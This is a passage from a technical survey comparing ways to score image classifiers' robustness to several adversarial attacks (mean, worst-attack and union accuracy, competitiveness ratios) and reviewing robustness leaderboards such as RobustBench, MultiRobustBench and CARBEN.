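The worst-attack score averages over pictures and then picks an attack. The union picks the most damaging attack for each picture and then averages.

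AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way, but all four search the same permitted set, so combining them only improves the estimate of robust accuracy for that set. A union of L2 noise and warping describes a more powerful attacker, who can choose from both sets of images.

Papers define "union" differently. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) counts only the pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it reports a union accuracy of 18.23% over L1, L2 and L∞ noise for a model with 28.40% accuracy under L1 noise alone. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines "union robustness" as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 noise. If those were 50% and 30%, it would report 40%, although at most 30% of the pictures could survive both attacks.

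### How far apart the scores can be

A picture that survives every attack also survives the worst one, so the union cannot exceed the lowest single accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) notes for Lp attacks. The lowest accuracy in turn cannot exceed the average:

$$\mathrm{Union}(f) \;\le\; \min_A \mathrm{Acc}(A,f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_A \mathrm{Acc}(A,f)$$

The union score can be far lower than the mean and the worst-attack score. Suppose that warping, recolouring and snow each leave a model with 60% accuracy, so each fools the model on four pictures in ten. If all three fool it on the same four pictures, the union is 60%. If warping fools it on pictures 1 to 4, recolouring on 5 to 8 and snow on 9, 10, 1 and 2, the model gets every picture wrong under at least one attack and the union is 0%. The mean and the worst-attack score are 60% in both cases. If the failures were statistically independent,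 the union would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

There is also a lower limit, because the pictures lost to at least one attack cannot outnumber the losses to all attacks added together:

$$\mathrm{Union}(f) \;\ge\; \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_A \big(1 - \mathrm{Acc}(A,f)\big)\Big)$$

If three attacks each leave 90% accuracy, their union accuracy is therefore between 70% and 90%. At the accuracies typical of held-out tests, the lower limit is zero. To work out the union, a reader needs the results for each picture, which a table of accuracies doesn't include.

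Kaufmann and colleagues rank models by mean accuracy, but their results for single attacks also set an upper limit on union accuracy, since a model can't do better on the union than under its worst attack. Eight of the ten models in the main comparison have an accuracy of 2.5% or less under their worst core attack, so their union accuracies are at most 2.5% too. The mean accuracies of these eight range from 1.6% to 22.3%. A union over the core attacks would barely distinguish them, which is a good reason to track progress on this benchmark with an average.

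A failed search can distort the worst-attack score much more than the mean. If the doubtful JPEG accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-large were really zero, its mean would fall only slightly, but its worst-attack score would drop from 14.2%, its accuracy under Snow, to zero.

### The ImageNet-100 comparison

Laidlaw and colleagues report union accuracy as well as accuracy against each attack, so their results show how far the summary scores diverge in practice. They tested ResNet-50 networks on the 100-class ImageNet subset against five attacks (L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv) at the medium bounds. They trained two of the networks with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses images bounded by LPIPS distance and none of the five attacks. PAT-self measures that distance with the network being trained, and PAT-AlexNet with AlexNet. The means and lowest accuracies below are calculated from the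 published figures.

| Training | Mean of five attacks, % | Lowest accuracy, % | Union, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 22.5 | 3.7 (L2) | 0.5 |
| All attacks, one chosen at random per step | 32.0 | 1.4 (StAdv) | 0.9 |
| L2 noise | 39.5 | 22.8 (StAdv) | 12.3 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 44.7 | 39.0 (StAdv) | 25.5 |
| PAT-self | 46.4 | 37.7 (L2) | 32.5 |

PAT-self's mean accuracy across the attacks is 6.9 points higher than the L2-trained network's, and its union accuracy is 20.2 points higher, more than two and a half times the L2-trained network's. The L2-trained network is weak against StAdv, and it misclassifies nearly half of the images it gets right under StAdv when they are subjected to the other attacks. PAT-self misclassifies only about one in seven of the images it gets right under the L2 attack when they are subjected to the others.

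The worst-attack score and the union can also rank models differently. PAT-AlexNet's accuracy under its worst attack is 39.0%, slightly higher than PAT-self's 37.7%, but its union accuracy is 7 points lower because its failures under the different attacks are spread over more images.

The random-attack network is the clearest example of how a mean can mislead. Its average of 32.0% suggests moderate robustness, but StAdv defeats it almost completely, even though StAdv was one of its training attacks.

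Failures under different attacks overlap a good deal. If they were independent, the L2-trained network's union accuracy would be the product of its five accuracies, 0.8%, but it is actually 12.3%. Part of the overlap is trivial, since the network misclassifies 24.7% of the pictures before any attack and these count as failures under all five. Some pictures are probably also easy to classify whatever the attacker does. The overlap varies between models, so no fixed formula converts a mean into a union.

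### What each score assumes about the attacker

A mean fits the attacker assumed in the definition of unforeseen robustness, who picks a method at random without looking at the picture.

The worst-attack score fits an attacker who must use the same method on every image but knows which method works best against this model. Someone selling a ready-made image filter for getting past a moderation system would be in roughly this position.

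The union fits an attacker who can choose a different attack for each picture. With white-box access, the attacker can run every attack in private and submit whichever result works. Without that access, retrying can be enough, since a user whose warped picture is blocked can upload a recoloured one. This attacker is less realistic if the system limits retries and hides its decisions, unless the attacker has a copy of the model.

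Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two error rates, one averaged over the attacks and one based on the worst attack for each picture. They consider the average the clearest measure of trade-offs between attack types, but think the worst case is more natural for security. They also turn each error rate into a training method, with "avg" training on adversarial examples from all the attacks and "max" training only on the most damaging example for each picture.

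Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The network trained with "avg" had a mean of 41.2% and a union of 14.7%, while the one trained with "max" had a mean of 40.0% and a union of 21.4%. Each did better on the score that its training targeted. Compared with the "avg" network, the "max" network was 14 points less accurate under L∞ attack but almost 20 points more accurate under StAdv, the attack that most reduced the "avg" network's accuracy. The score a benchmark uses therefore also affects which defences developers will build for it.

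Even the union leaves out attackers who mix methods within one picture. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who splits a budget, spending a share $\beta$ on one kind of change and the remaining $1-\beta$ on another. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of Lp noise gains nothing. The harm that Lp noise does to the classifier's score is proportional to its size, so if full budgets would lower the score by $D_1$ and $D_2$, the mixture lowers it by

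$$\beta D_1 + (1-\beta) D_2 \;\le\; \max(D_1, D_2)$$

Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. A proof for a simple linear case and tests on trained networks both showed that combining L∞ noise with a small rotation made a stronger attack than using either alone.

### Hard attacks and the competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues object that one very hard attack can largely determine a union score. If the best model does no better than guessing under that attack, no model's union score will be better than guessing, however well the model handles the other attacks.

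The Lagrangian attack of Laidlaw and colleagues comes close to this. None of their ImageNet-100 networks kept more than 2.4% accuracy under it. Adding it to the five attacks above would lower every union accuracy to 2.4% or less and nearly eliminate the 20-point gap between PAT-self and the L2-trained network.

To correct for difficulty, Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio (CR) divides each accuracy by the reference accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}^*(A)$. It has an average and a worst form:

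$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{A \in K} \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(A,f)}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(A)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(f) = 100 \times \min_{A \in K} \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(A,f)}{\mathrm{Acc}^*(A)}$$

In MultiRobustBench, $K$ contains nine attack types at 20 sizes each, plus the unaltered pictures.

The same calculation works for the ImageNet-100 results, with the network trained against each attack as the reference. PAT-self then has an average ratio of 77 and a worst ratio of 65, and the L2-trained network has 68 and 35. PAT-self's accuracy is lowest under L2 noise, at 37.7%, but the reference network reached only 41.0% there. It falls furthest short of the reference on ReColorAdv, with 45.1% against 69.3%, which suggests more room to improve on that attack.

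PAT-self misclassifies 62% of the pictures under L2 noise, and an attacker would not care how hard that noise is to resist. If every available model fails against a realistic attack, a union score near zero is correct, and a company deciding whether to deploy one of them needs to see it. The objection is stronger when the attack is unrealistic, for instance because it distorts pictures so much that people can no longer recognise them. In that case the better remedy is to reduce the attack's size or drop it.

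Dividing by a very low reference accuracy also magnifies small differences. A network trained against the Lagrangian attack had 1.6% accuracy under that attack, so PAT-self's 2.4% accuracy becomes a ratio of 150%, and the L2-trained network's 0.5% becomes 31%.

Dai and colleagues present the worst ratio as a fix for the bias in union accuracy, but it changes what the attacker can do as well as the scale. It takes the minimum over attacks, each scored on the whole test set, so the attacker can no longer choose a different method for each picture. In the earlier example with three attacks at 60%, the worst ratio would be at least 60 even if every picture were misclassified under at least one of the attacks.

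A useless model can also score well on the worst ratio. The program that always answers "cat" keeps its 10% accuracy under any attack, and no reference accuracy exceeds 100%, so its worst ratio is at least 10. The best defence on the leaderboard has 3.30. The defences' low scores reflect a real weakness, since each does worse than guessing under some attack. The comparison also shows that the worst ratio should be read only alongside the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

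Scores and rankings also depend on how the accuracies are divided. Dai and colleagues tried dividing a model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even when the two come from different attacks. Suppose the reference accuracies for three attacks are 80, 50 and 20%, and a model's accuracies are 60, 10 and 8%. Its worst attack-by-attack ratio is 10/50, or 20%, while dividing the two lowest accuracies gives 8/20, or 40%. This second method can never give a lower score than the worst ratio, and it reversed the order of the top three models on the worst-case leaderboard. Dai and colleagues kept the attack-by-attack ratio because it is easier to interpret.

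### Why a ratio of 100 may be out of reach

The reference accuracies come from different networks, each trained against a different attack, so one network may be unable to achieve them all even if each is achievable separately.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on a simple artificial task, no single classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over an L∞ attack and an L1 attack with suitable bounds. The task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with the label. Small L∞ noise can reverse the correlation of every weak feature but cannot flip the strong feature. L1 noise can flip the strong feature, but doing so uses up the whole perturbation allowed and leaves the weak features unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists L∞ noise, and one that adds up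 the weak features resists L1 noise.

If the two specialists each reached 95%, the highest possible average ratio for one classifier would be about 53. A developer with a score of 53 might conclude that the model was only about half as robust as it could be, even though no better model exists. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar but less extreme trade-off on real image data, where training against several attacks usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each one separately.

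Scionis and colleagues use existing models as the reference instead of training specialists. For each image, they find the smallest change that fools each model in a pool, then keep the largest of these changes. The kept values form a "defense frontier". A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve of accuracy against ε, divided by the area under the frontier's curve.

The score is easy to calculate by hand because the area under such a curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change. Suppose model A needs changes of at least 8 and 3 to fail on two pictures, and model B needs at least 2 and 6. The frontier takes the larger value for each picture, 8 and 6, which average 7. Model A averages 5.5 and scores 5.5/7, or 0.79, and model B averages 4 and scores 4/7, or 0.57.

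The index never exceeds 1, but it depends on the pool of models, so adding a stronger model can lower the other models' scores. It also needs a common unit of perturbation size, and Scionis and colleagues report it separately for each norm. Combining the norms into one score again requires a choice between the average and the worst case. One of their CIFAR-10 models, trained on L∞ noise, scores 25.5, 54.2 and 87.7% under L1, L2 and L∞. Another, trained on all three norms, scores 60.0, 60.4 and 45.6%. Their averages are almost the same, 55.8 and 55.3%, but their lowest scores are 25.5 and 45.6%.

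### Near-duplicate attacks

An average gives more weight to the most common kind of attack in the suite. In the ImageNet-100 results, the network trained on L∞ noise has a mean of 22.5% over the five attacks, and a network trained on JPEG noise has 22.3%. Counting the JPEG attack twice reverses their ranking, lowering the L∞-trained network's mean to 20.5% and raising the JPEG-trained network's to 31.1%. Their unions stay at 0.5% and 0.1%, because an exact copy of an attack causes no errors on additional pictures.

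MultiRobustBench has a milder version of this problem. Its two JPEG attacks account for two ninths of the attack portion of its average. The two variants do not fool a model on exactly the same images, but adding a close variant should lower a union score only slightly. An evaluator who wants to keep both could average them first and count the result as one attack.

mUAR gives equal weight to each attack type in the same way. Dai and colleagues argue that it can therefore still be biased by the difficulty of the types, but this objection seems weak. Each UAR already divides by reference accuracies, and the average competitiveness ratio also weights its nine attack types equally.

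Adding easy attacks to a suite raises the mean. If a model averages 30% accuracy across four attacks, adding a fifth under which it keeps 80% raises the average to 40%, though the model is no safer. Union accuracy can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added. This makes it hard to inflate, but it also means that a union over three attacks and a union over eight are not comparable.

The union accuracy over 20 sizes of the same attack equals the accuracy at the largest size, provided the search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Reporting a union therefore requires choosing one realistic size per attack. Averages can include all 20 sizes, so they depend less on that choice.

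### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues also measure how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. They define the difficulty $s(P)$ of an attack as the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained against it. The stability constant compares attacks $P_1$ that the developer knew about with any other attacks $P_2$ in the suite whose difficulty is within $\alpha$:

$$L_\alpha(f) = \max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{learner}},\; P_2 \in K \\ 0 < |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\mathrm{Acc}(P_1,f) - \mathrm{Acc}(P_2,f)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

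MultiRobustBench sets $\alpha$ to 3 percentage points. Suppose specialists have an error rate of 40% under L2 noise and 42% under a warping attack, a gap of 2 points. If a model trained on L2 noise has 60% accuracy under the first attack and 30% under the second, a gap of 30 points, its ratio is 30/2, or 15. The constant is the largest such ratio, and lower is better.

A developer would reasonably want a model to handle a new attack about as well as an equally hard familiar one, but the ratio's denominator, the difference in difficulty between two attacks, can be almost zero. The published constants for the adversarially trained models run from 458 to 5,823. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so if both parts of the ratio use the same unit, a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.02 points. That difference amounts to fewer than two of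 the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Retraining the reference networks could easily change it, and the constant would change too.

Comparisons between models with different training are even less reliable. One model on the leaderboard has a constant of only 1.75. It was trained without adversarial examples, so the formula compares its accuracy on unaltered pictures with its accuracy under attacks that are almost as easy. Reducing $\alpha$ to 1 point lowers its constant to zero, because few attacks are that easy. Dai and colleagues therefore advise comparing constants only between models trained against the same attacks. The plain accuracy gap between two equally hard attacks, 30 points in the example, would give most of the same information without the unstable division.

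### Matching the score to the question

Union accuracy over realistic attacks at realistic sizes is the right main score for a company that expects attackers to retry or to have a copy of the model. If attackers have to commit to one method, worst-attack accuracy is enough. A mean estimates the error rate in ordinary use only if its weights resemble the mix of attacks the system will face, so a company with logs of past attacks should use them to set the weights.

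For researchers comparing defences, UA2 can still show progress when union scores are all close to zero. The average competitiveness ratio or mUAR can help distinguish whether a low score reflects a weak defence or a hard attack. The worst ratio identifies the attack on which a specialist most outperforms the model.

Evaluators help readers most by publishing a table with one row per picture and one column per attack, marking each success and failure. Readers can use it to calculate the mean, the worst case and the union, reweight near-duplicates, or leave out an attack they consider unrealistic. Evaluators who want only the union can save computation by stopping work on a picture as soon as one attack succeeds, but they lose the accuracies for the attacks they skipped.

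## Leaderboards for robustness to many attacks

A leaderboard tests many published models with the same attacks and ranks them. RobustBench has a separate table for each type of attack, MultiRobustBench combines results from nine attack types into one score, and CARBEN applies several changes to the same picture.

| Leaderboard | Attacks | Sizes | Ranks models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | L∞ noise, L2 noise and common corruptions, in separate tables | one per noise table, five severity levels for corruptions | accuracy in each table |
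| MultiRobustBench | nine attack types | 20 per type | average or worst competitiveness ratio |
| CARBEN | L∞ noise combined with rotation and four colour changes | one range per component | accuracy under the combined attack |

### RobustBench

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The L∞ bound is 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the L2 bound is 0.5. For common corruptions, the score is the average accuracy over 15 kinds of random degradation at five severity levels.

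Each noise table tests models on the norm used in their training, so the L∞ table doesn't show how a model trained on L∞ noise does under L2 noise or warping. *RobustBench* presents this match between training and testing as an advantage, and lists testing on other threat models among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. The match is reasonable for checking a developer's claim of robustness to L∞ noise, since that claim doesn't cover warping, but a company deploying the model still needs to know how it handles warping. *CARBEN* (2022) objects that RobustBench leaves out combined attacks and "semantic" ones, such as colour changes, and that this omission could bias its ranking.

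Like MultiRobustBench, RobustBench requires defences to have generally nonzero gradients and to use no randomness or optimization loop during classification. Randomness hinders attacks, and it also means that the same picture can get different answers on different runs, so robust accuracy would need another definition. The organizers concede that these rules may discourage research on other kinds of defence, and they plan to relax them once reliable standard tests exist. The rules also exclude some randomized defences with proofs of robustness, although RobustBench recognises that these defences do more than hinder attacks.

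Developers must also publish a paper on the method and share the trained network so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers can temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it.

Anyone may submit a result from an adaptive attack. If the attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column. The organizers want such submissions partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. They also added a warning to the package that appears when Square Attack, the component that needs no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests that the gradients were misleading.

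A closer look at the defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer led to the warning. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%. In 2021 it was the only flagged entry. A model that defeats both Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks would not trigger the warning.

By mid-2025, the best CIFAR-10 model in *RobustBench*'s downloadable collection had 73.71% accuracy under L∞ noise, up from 66.56% for the 2021 leader. The top two ImageNet models had 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images in RobustBench's fixed sample of 5,000. That gap is too small to show which model is better, because changing the version of a software library can shift a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to eight images.

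### The design of MultiRobustBench

For MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 existing models on CIFAR-10 under nine attack types, each at 20 sizes, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. Five models were trained on L1, L2 and L∞ noise together, four on L∞ noise alone, four on L2 noise alone and two on LPIPS-bounded images. The last was trained on random perturbations instead of adversarial examples.

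The "% attacks seen" column gives the share of tests that match a model's training. There are 181 tests, including one on the unaltered pictures. For a model trained on L2 noise up to 0.5, the matching tests are the unaltered pictures and L2 noise at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, which makes 5 of 181, or 2.76%. The share is 8.84% for the models trained on three norms and 11.60% for the LPIPS-trained models.

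The column counts only attacks of the same named type. But LPIPS-bounded images can contain slight noise, warping and recolouring, so 11.60% understates how much relevant training the LPIPS-trained models have had.

Dai and colleagues rank the models twice, by average and by worst competitiveness ratio. These ratios are probably slightly too low, because they kept the version of each reference network that did best on the test set. Visitors to the website can recalculate the scores for a subset of attack types, compare up to five defences and see accuracy curves for each attack, but their choices don't affect the official rankings.

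### Results for the 16 models

A wide network trained on all three norms with extra images has the highest average ratio, 67.76. A network trained on L2 noise and a million synthetic images is second, with 65.44. The top network's method without the extra images is third, with 63.54.

One of the LPIPS-trained models has the highest worst-case ratio, at only 3.30. Under at least one attack, its accuracy is about a thirtieth that of a network trained against that attack.

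Warping attacks are generally the hardest for these models. The best average ratio any of them reaches is 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv. The ratio already adjusts for the difficulty of each attack, so these low figures mean that the models fall far short of specialists. None of the 16 leaderboard models was trained directly on Elastic or StAdv, while 13 were trained on pixel noise. If most had been trained on warping instead, noise might well have been the hardest.

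### Longer training, larger networks and more data

Dai and colleagues also trained their own ResNet-18 networks to find out what affects the scores. They trained the networks for 200 passes through the data and tested them every five passes. Longer training generally raised the average ratio and lowered the worst one.

With LPIPS training, the fall came from Elastic, and the worst ratios for most other attacks improved. Adding Elastic images to the training hardly changed the curves, so a lack of warped training images is probably not the whole explanation.

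For L∞ and L2 training, the worst ratio fell quickly in the first 50 passes and then stayed roughly level. Dai and colleagues point out that an untrained network guesses, so its worst ratio is higher than that of any model on the leaderboard. Much of the early fall therefore happens because the network stops guessing, so the fall is not a reason for developers to train for less time.

Larger networks did not help consistently. Dai and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. The results for L∞ training fit this explanation, since the 101-layer network was much more accurate on unaltered pictures but had a lower ratio. With LPIPS training, the larger networks were also less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the training settings may have suited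 them badly. The larger LPIPS-trained networks still tended to have better worst ratios on StAdv and ReColorAdv. The top three models on the average leaderboard are also all WideResNet-28-10s, which are larger than a ResNet-18.

Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio for every kind of training tested. The worst ratio changed little with LPIPS and L∞ training, fell with L2 training and rose with training on three norms. With LPIPS training, the extra images helped against noise but clearly hurt the worst ratios on StAdv and ReColorAdv.

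One of these networks reached an average ratio of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues describe as the best result so far. But they tested their own networks with weaker noise attacks to save time, including PGD with only ten steps, and they say elsewhere in the paper that these scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard. The network may not beat 67.76 under the leaderboard's attacks.

### How far the largest sizes decide the worst case

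The worst ratio is the minimum over all 181 tests, so a single very large distortion can determine it. For pixel noise, the largest sizes are well beyond what the models trained on:

| Attack | Largest size tested | Bound used in training | Largest size divided by training bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30 | 7.84 | 3.8 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.031 | 3.2 |
| LPIPS | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

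The reference network, by contrast, is trained at the size being tested. Suppose it has 70% accuracy under L2 noise at size 0.5 and 30% at 2.5, while a model trained only at 0.5 has 65% and 1%. The model reaches 93% of the reference network's accuracy at 0.5 and 3% at 2.5. The leaderboard would report the 3%, although the model does almost as well as the reference network at the size it was trained on.

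An L∞ size of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 25 on the scale of 255. Dai and colleagues describe their suite as a set of imperceptible attacks, which is hard to reconcile with changes this large. If users would notice and reject such pictures, results at this size should not decide a ranking.

Modest distortions, as well as large noise, cause the low scores. In Dai and colleagues' own experiments with LPIPS training, the elastic attack dominated the worst ratio. Even at its largest size, this attack limits each arrow's components to one pixel before smoothing, on pictures 32 pixels wide, so people should have no trouble recognising the result.

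The average ratios also suggest that the models fail on Elastic well before the end of the range. The best model's average over the 20 Elastic sizes is 38.48. If its ratio fell in a straight line from 100, it would reach zero about three quarters of the way through. Leaving out the largest size would then keep the worst Elastic ratio at zero, while stopping the range at half a pixel would raise it to about 35. The actual decline may not be linear, but the average is too low for a model that does well at nearly every size and fails only at the largest.

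The finding that these models are weak against warping seems sound, but a figure as low as 3.30 depends on where the range ends. Calculating the worst ratio separately for small, medium and large distortions would be more useful than giving a single minimum.

### Composite attacks in CARBEN

CARBEN ranks models by their resistance to composite attacks, which apply several kinds of changes to an image in sequence. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai et al., 2023) uses PGD to adjust each component of the attack.

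CARBEN's attack also optimizes the order of the changes, which affects the final picture. Suppose the attacker raises brightness by adding 0.2 to every pixel value and reduces contrast by multiplying every pixel value by 0.7. A pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.49 if the brightness changes first and 0.55 if the contrast changes first. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so trying them all on every picture would take a lot of computation.

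Hsiung and colleagues give these ranges for CIFAR-10:

| Component | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | −π to π, the full colour circle |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° |
| L∞ noise | up to 8/255 |

Dai and colleagues call the colour changes and rotations weak because they cause few errors. The changes themselves can still be large, since the hue shifts in this table cover the full colour circle and can make a red car green. A single number controls each change, so the search has much less to adjust than in ReColorAdv or StAdv. The MultiRobustBench website shows results for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast attacks but leaves them out of the rankings because they are weak.

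The sixth component, L∞ noise, is much stronger, so CARBEN's scores probably depend a good deal on ordinary L∞ robustness, which RobustBench already measures. The leaderboard would need to list each model's accuracy under the noise alone and under the full attack to show what the combination adds. Dai and colleagues also object that CARBEN tests only one strength and reports plain accuracy.

### Computing cost and small datasets

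Testing against even one attack takes a lot of computation. In *RobustBench*, running AutoAttack at one L∞ size on a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 took 11.8 hours on one GPU. MultiRobustBench has nine attack types and needs up to five runs per type for each image. At 11.8 hours each, 45 runs would take about 22 days. The actual time should be lower, because MultiRobustBench uses shorter searches for most attacks and only part of AutoAttack for noise. Dai and colleagues still name computing time as the main obstacle to testing large networks and ImageNet.

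Better defences also take longer to test. AutoAttack stops working on a picture once it has found an adversarial example, so it takes longer on a robust model than on a weak one. The leading models have also grown. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model had 70 layers in 2021 and 94 in the mid-2025 collection.

RobustBench limits the compute needed for ImageNet by using only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, on which AutoAttack took 1.6 hours for a ResNet-18. MultiRobustBench could probably limit its compute in a similar way by testing fewer sizes of each attack. Adding ImageNet would bring more than larger images, because ImageNet is also better suited to the snow, fog and Gabor texture attacks that MultiRobustBench's website shows but does not rank.

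Admitting the excluded defences would take even more work, since each randomized or test-time defence may need its own attack. *MSU Defenses Video Quality Metrics Benchmark* (Vatolin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) admits more defences. Its leaderboard covers more than 20 defences under 14 attacks, but for programs that rate picture quality rather than for classifiers. It includes purification, which tries to clean a picture before the program rates it. The ranking for purification uses non-adaptive attacks, so an attacker who takes the cleaning step into account might do much more damage than the scores suggest.

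### Upkeep and newer leaderboards

Hosting a leaderboard is cheap. In 2021, RobustBench stored about 24 gigabytes of models on a plan that cost two dollars a month. Running the evaluations and correcting mistakes takes more effort. In May 2022, the organizers found that they had been resizing and cropping corrupted ImageNet images that were already the right size. Fixing this swapped the rankings of the top two models.

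*RobustBench* (2021) listed several possible new tables, including one for multiple Lp norms and one for a broad set of attacks unseen in training. By mid-2025, its collection of models still covered only L∞ noise, L2 noise and corruptions, although the organizers had added a second set of ImageNet corruptions in 2022. The newest papers in its CIFAR-10 L∞ table dated from 2024. As of September 2025, its code had last changed on 31 March, and its latest package release was from 11 April. The website has a separate code repository, so the leaderboard may still be accepting models.

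Dai and colleagues planned to add defences, stronger attacks and other datasets to their leaderboard. At the end of 2025, MultiRobustBench still used only the original nine attacks and CIFAR-10. The site had added a column for the amount of computation and instructions for submitting defences and attacks. It had also renamed "extra data" to "extra real data", which makes clear that synthetic images don't count. To add an attack, the organizers would have to train reference networks against it at 20 strengths and retest every model, which is far more work than adding a defence.

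The largest newer effort is OODRobustBench (2024), which tests 706 models under six unforeseen attacks and 23 shifts in the pictures themselves.

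## How rankings change when attacks are added

A benchmark's organizers can change its ranking by adding or dropping an attack, even if the models stay the same. How easily the order changes depends on the leading model's margin, the number of attacks already in the score, and how much the models differ in robustness to the new attack.

### The overturning rule

Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points in mean accuracy over $n$ attacks. A's leads on the individual attacks, minus its deficits, then add up to $ng$ points. If B leads by $d$ points on a new attack, A's lead in the new mean is

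$$g' = \frac{ng - d}{n+1}$$

If A leads B by an average of $g$ points across $n$ attacks, B overtakes A when it leads by more than $ng$ points on a newly added attack. With eight attacks and an average lead of 2 points, B needs to lead by more than 16 points on the new attack. If organizers add $k$ attacks at once, B's average lead on them has to exceed $ng/k$ points. If they drop an attack instead, A falls behind when it led by more than $ng$ points on that attack.

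Accuracies run from 0 to 100%, so adding one attack can't overturn a 12.5-point lead in average accuracy over eight attacks. Leads are usually much smaller. In the main results of the 2023 ImageNet-UA, adjacent models in the ranking are 1.3 to 4.5 points apart.

The rule applies only to means. In a ranking by worst-attack accuracy, one new attack can reverse the order of two models no matter how many attacks the suite already includes. For example, if A's lowest accuracy is 39% and B's is 37%, a new attack that leaves A at 20% and B at 40% puts B ahead, 37% to 20%.

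### The top two models in ImageNet-UA

DINOv2 ViT-large ranks first in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results, 1.9 points ahead of ViT-base, a smaller vision transformer adversarially trained on L∞ noise. The last column below is calculated from their published accuracies.

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large, % | L∞-trained ViT-base, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | +38.1 |
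| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | +16.3 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | +10.4 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | +5.3 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | +3.9 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | −7.5 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | −12.9 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | −38.3 |
| Mean | 27.7 | 25.8 | +1.9 |

DINOv2's lead over the ViT-base adds up to 15.3 points across the eight attacks, so a ninth attack would reverse the order if the ViT-base led by more than that. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested both models under L∞ noise, which doesn't count towards the score, and the ViT-base led by 41.8 points. If L∞ noise counted as a ninth attack, the ViT-base would lead by 29.3% to 26.3%. DINOv2's accuracy under that noise was measured with PGD and fell to zero under AutoAttack, so even 26.3% is too high.

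Adding L∞ noise would favour the ViT-base unfairly, because the model trained on it. Dropping an attack avoids this problem and can still put the ViT-base ahead. It leads 28.3% to 25.1% without Kaleidoscope, and 25.7% to 25.6% without Elastic.

It is debatable whether Kaleidoscope should decide first place, because its random polygons cause most of the accuracy loss in some models before any search. For example, the accuracy of a small L∞-trained Swin transformer fell from 71.1% to 10.2% under random polygons, and the search lowered it only to 5.1%. If the ViT-base behaves similarly, the attacker's choices explain little of DINOv2's largest lead.

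### The standard error across attacks

A standard error estimates how much the mean gap would vary if someone drew a different set of eight attacks. Both models faced the same attacks, so the calculation uses the differences in the table. Their standard deviation is 22.5 points, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{22.5}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 7.9$$

The gap of 1.9 points is about a quarter of its standard error. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −17 to +21 points, so the results on these eight attacks are very weak evidence of which model would do better on other attacks. If further attacks had the same spread, a suite would need about 550 attacks for a gap of 1.9 points to reach two standard errors.

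The calculation treats the eight attacks as independent random draws from the attacks a reader cares about, and the interval also assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed. Neither assumption holds well. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the core attacks for diversity and effectiveness, which may have made the differences larger than they would be in a random draw. The estimate of the spread is also unreliable, because Kaleidoscope and JPEG account for 83% of the variance. The standard error is therefore only a rough indication of the uncertainty.

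Readers interested in exactly these eight attacks can also ignore it, and for them DINOv2 leads on the published figures. Random starts are unlikely to change that, because they have little effect on the average score.

Models with similar training can be easier to separate. The ViT-base leads the next model, an L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base, by 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.8. An evaluator would have to drop at least four of the eight attacks to reverse this lead.

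### Larger L∞ training sizes in the 2019 study

Many papers on defences have reported robustness to a single kind of noise. When a suite has only one attack ($n = 1$), adding a second can overturn a defence's lead if another defence leads by more on the new attack.

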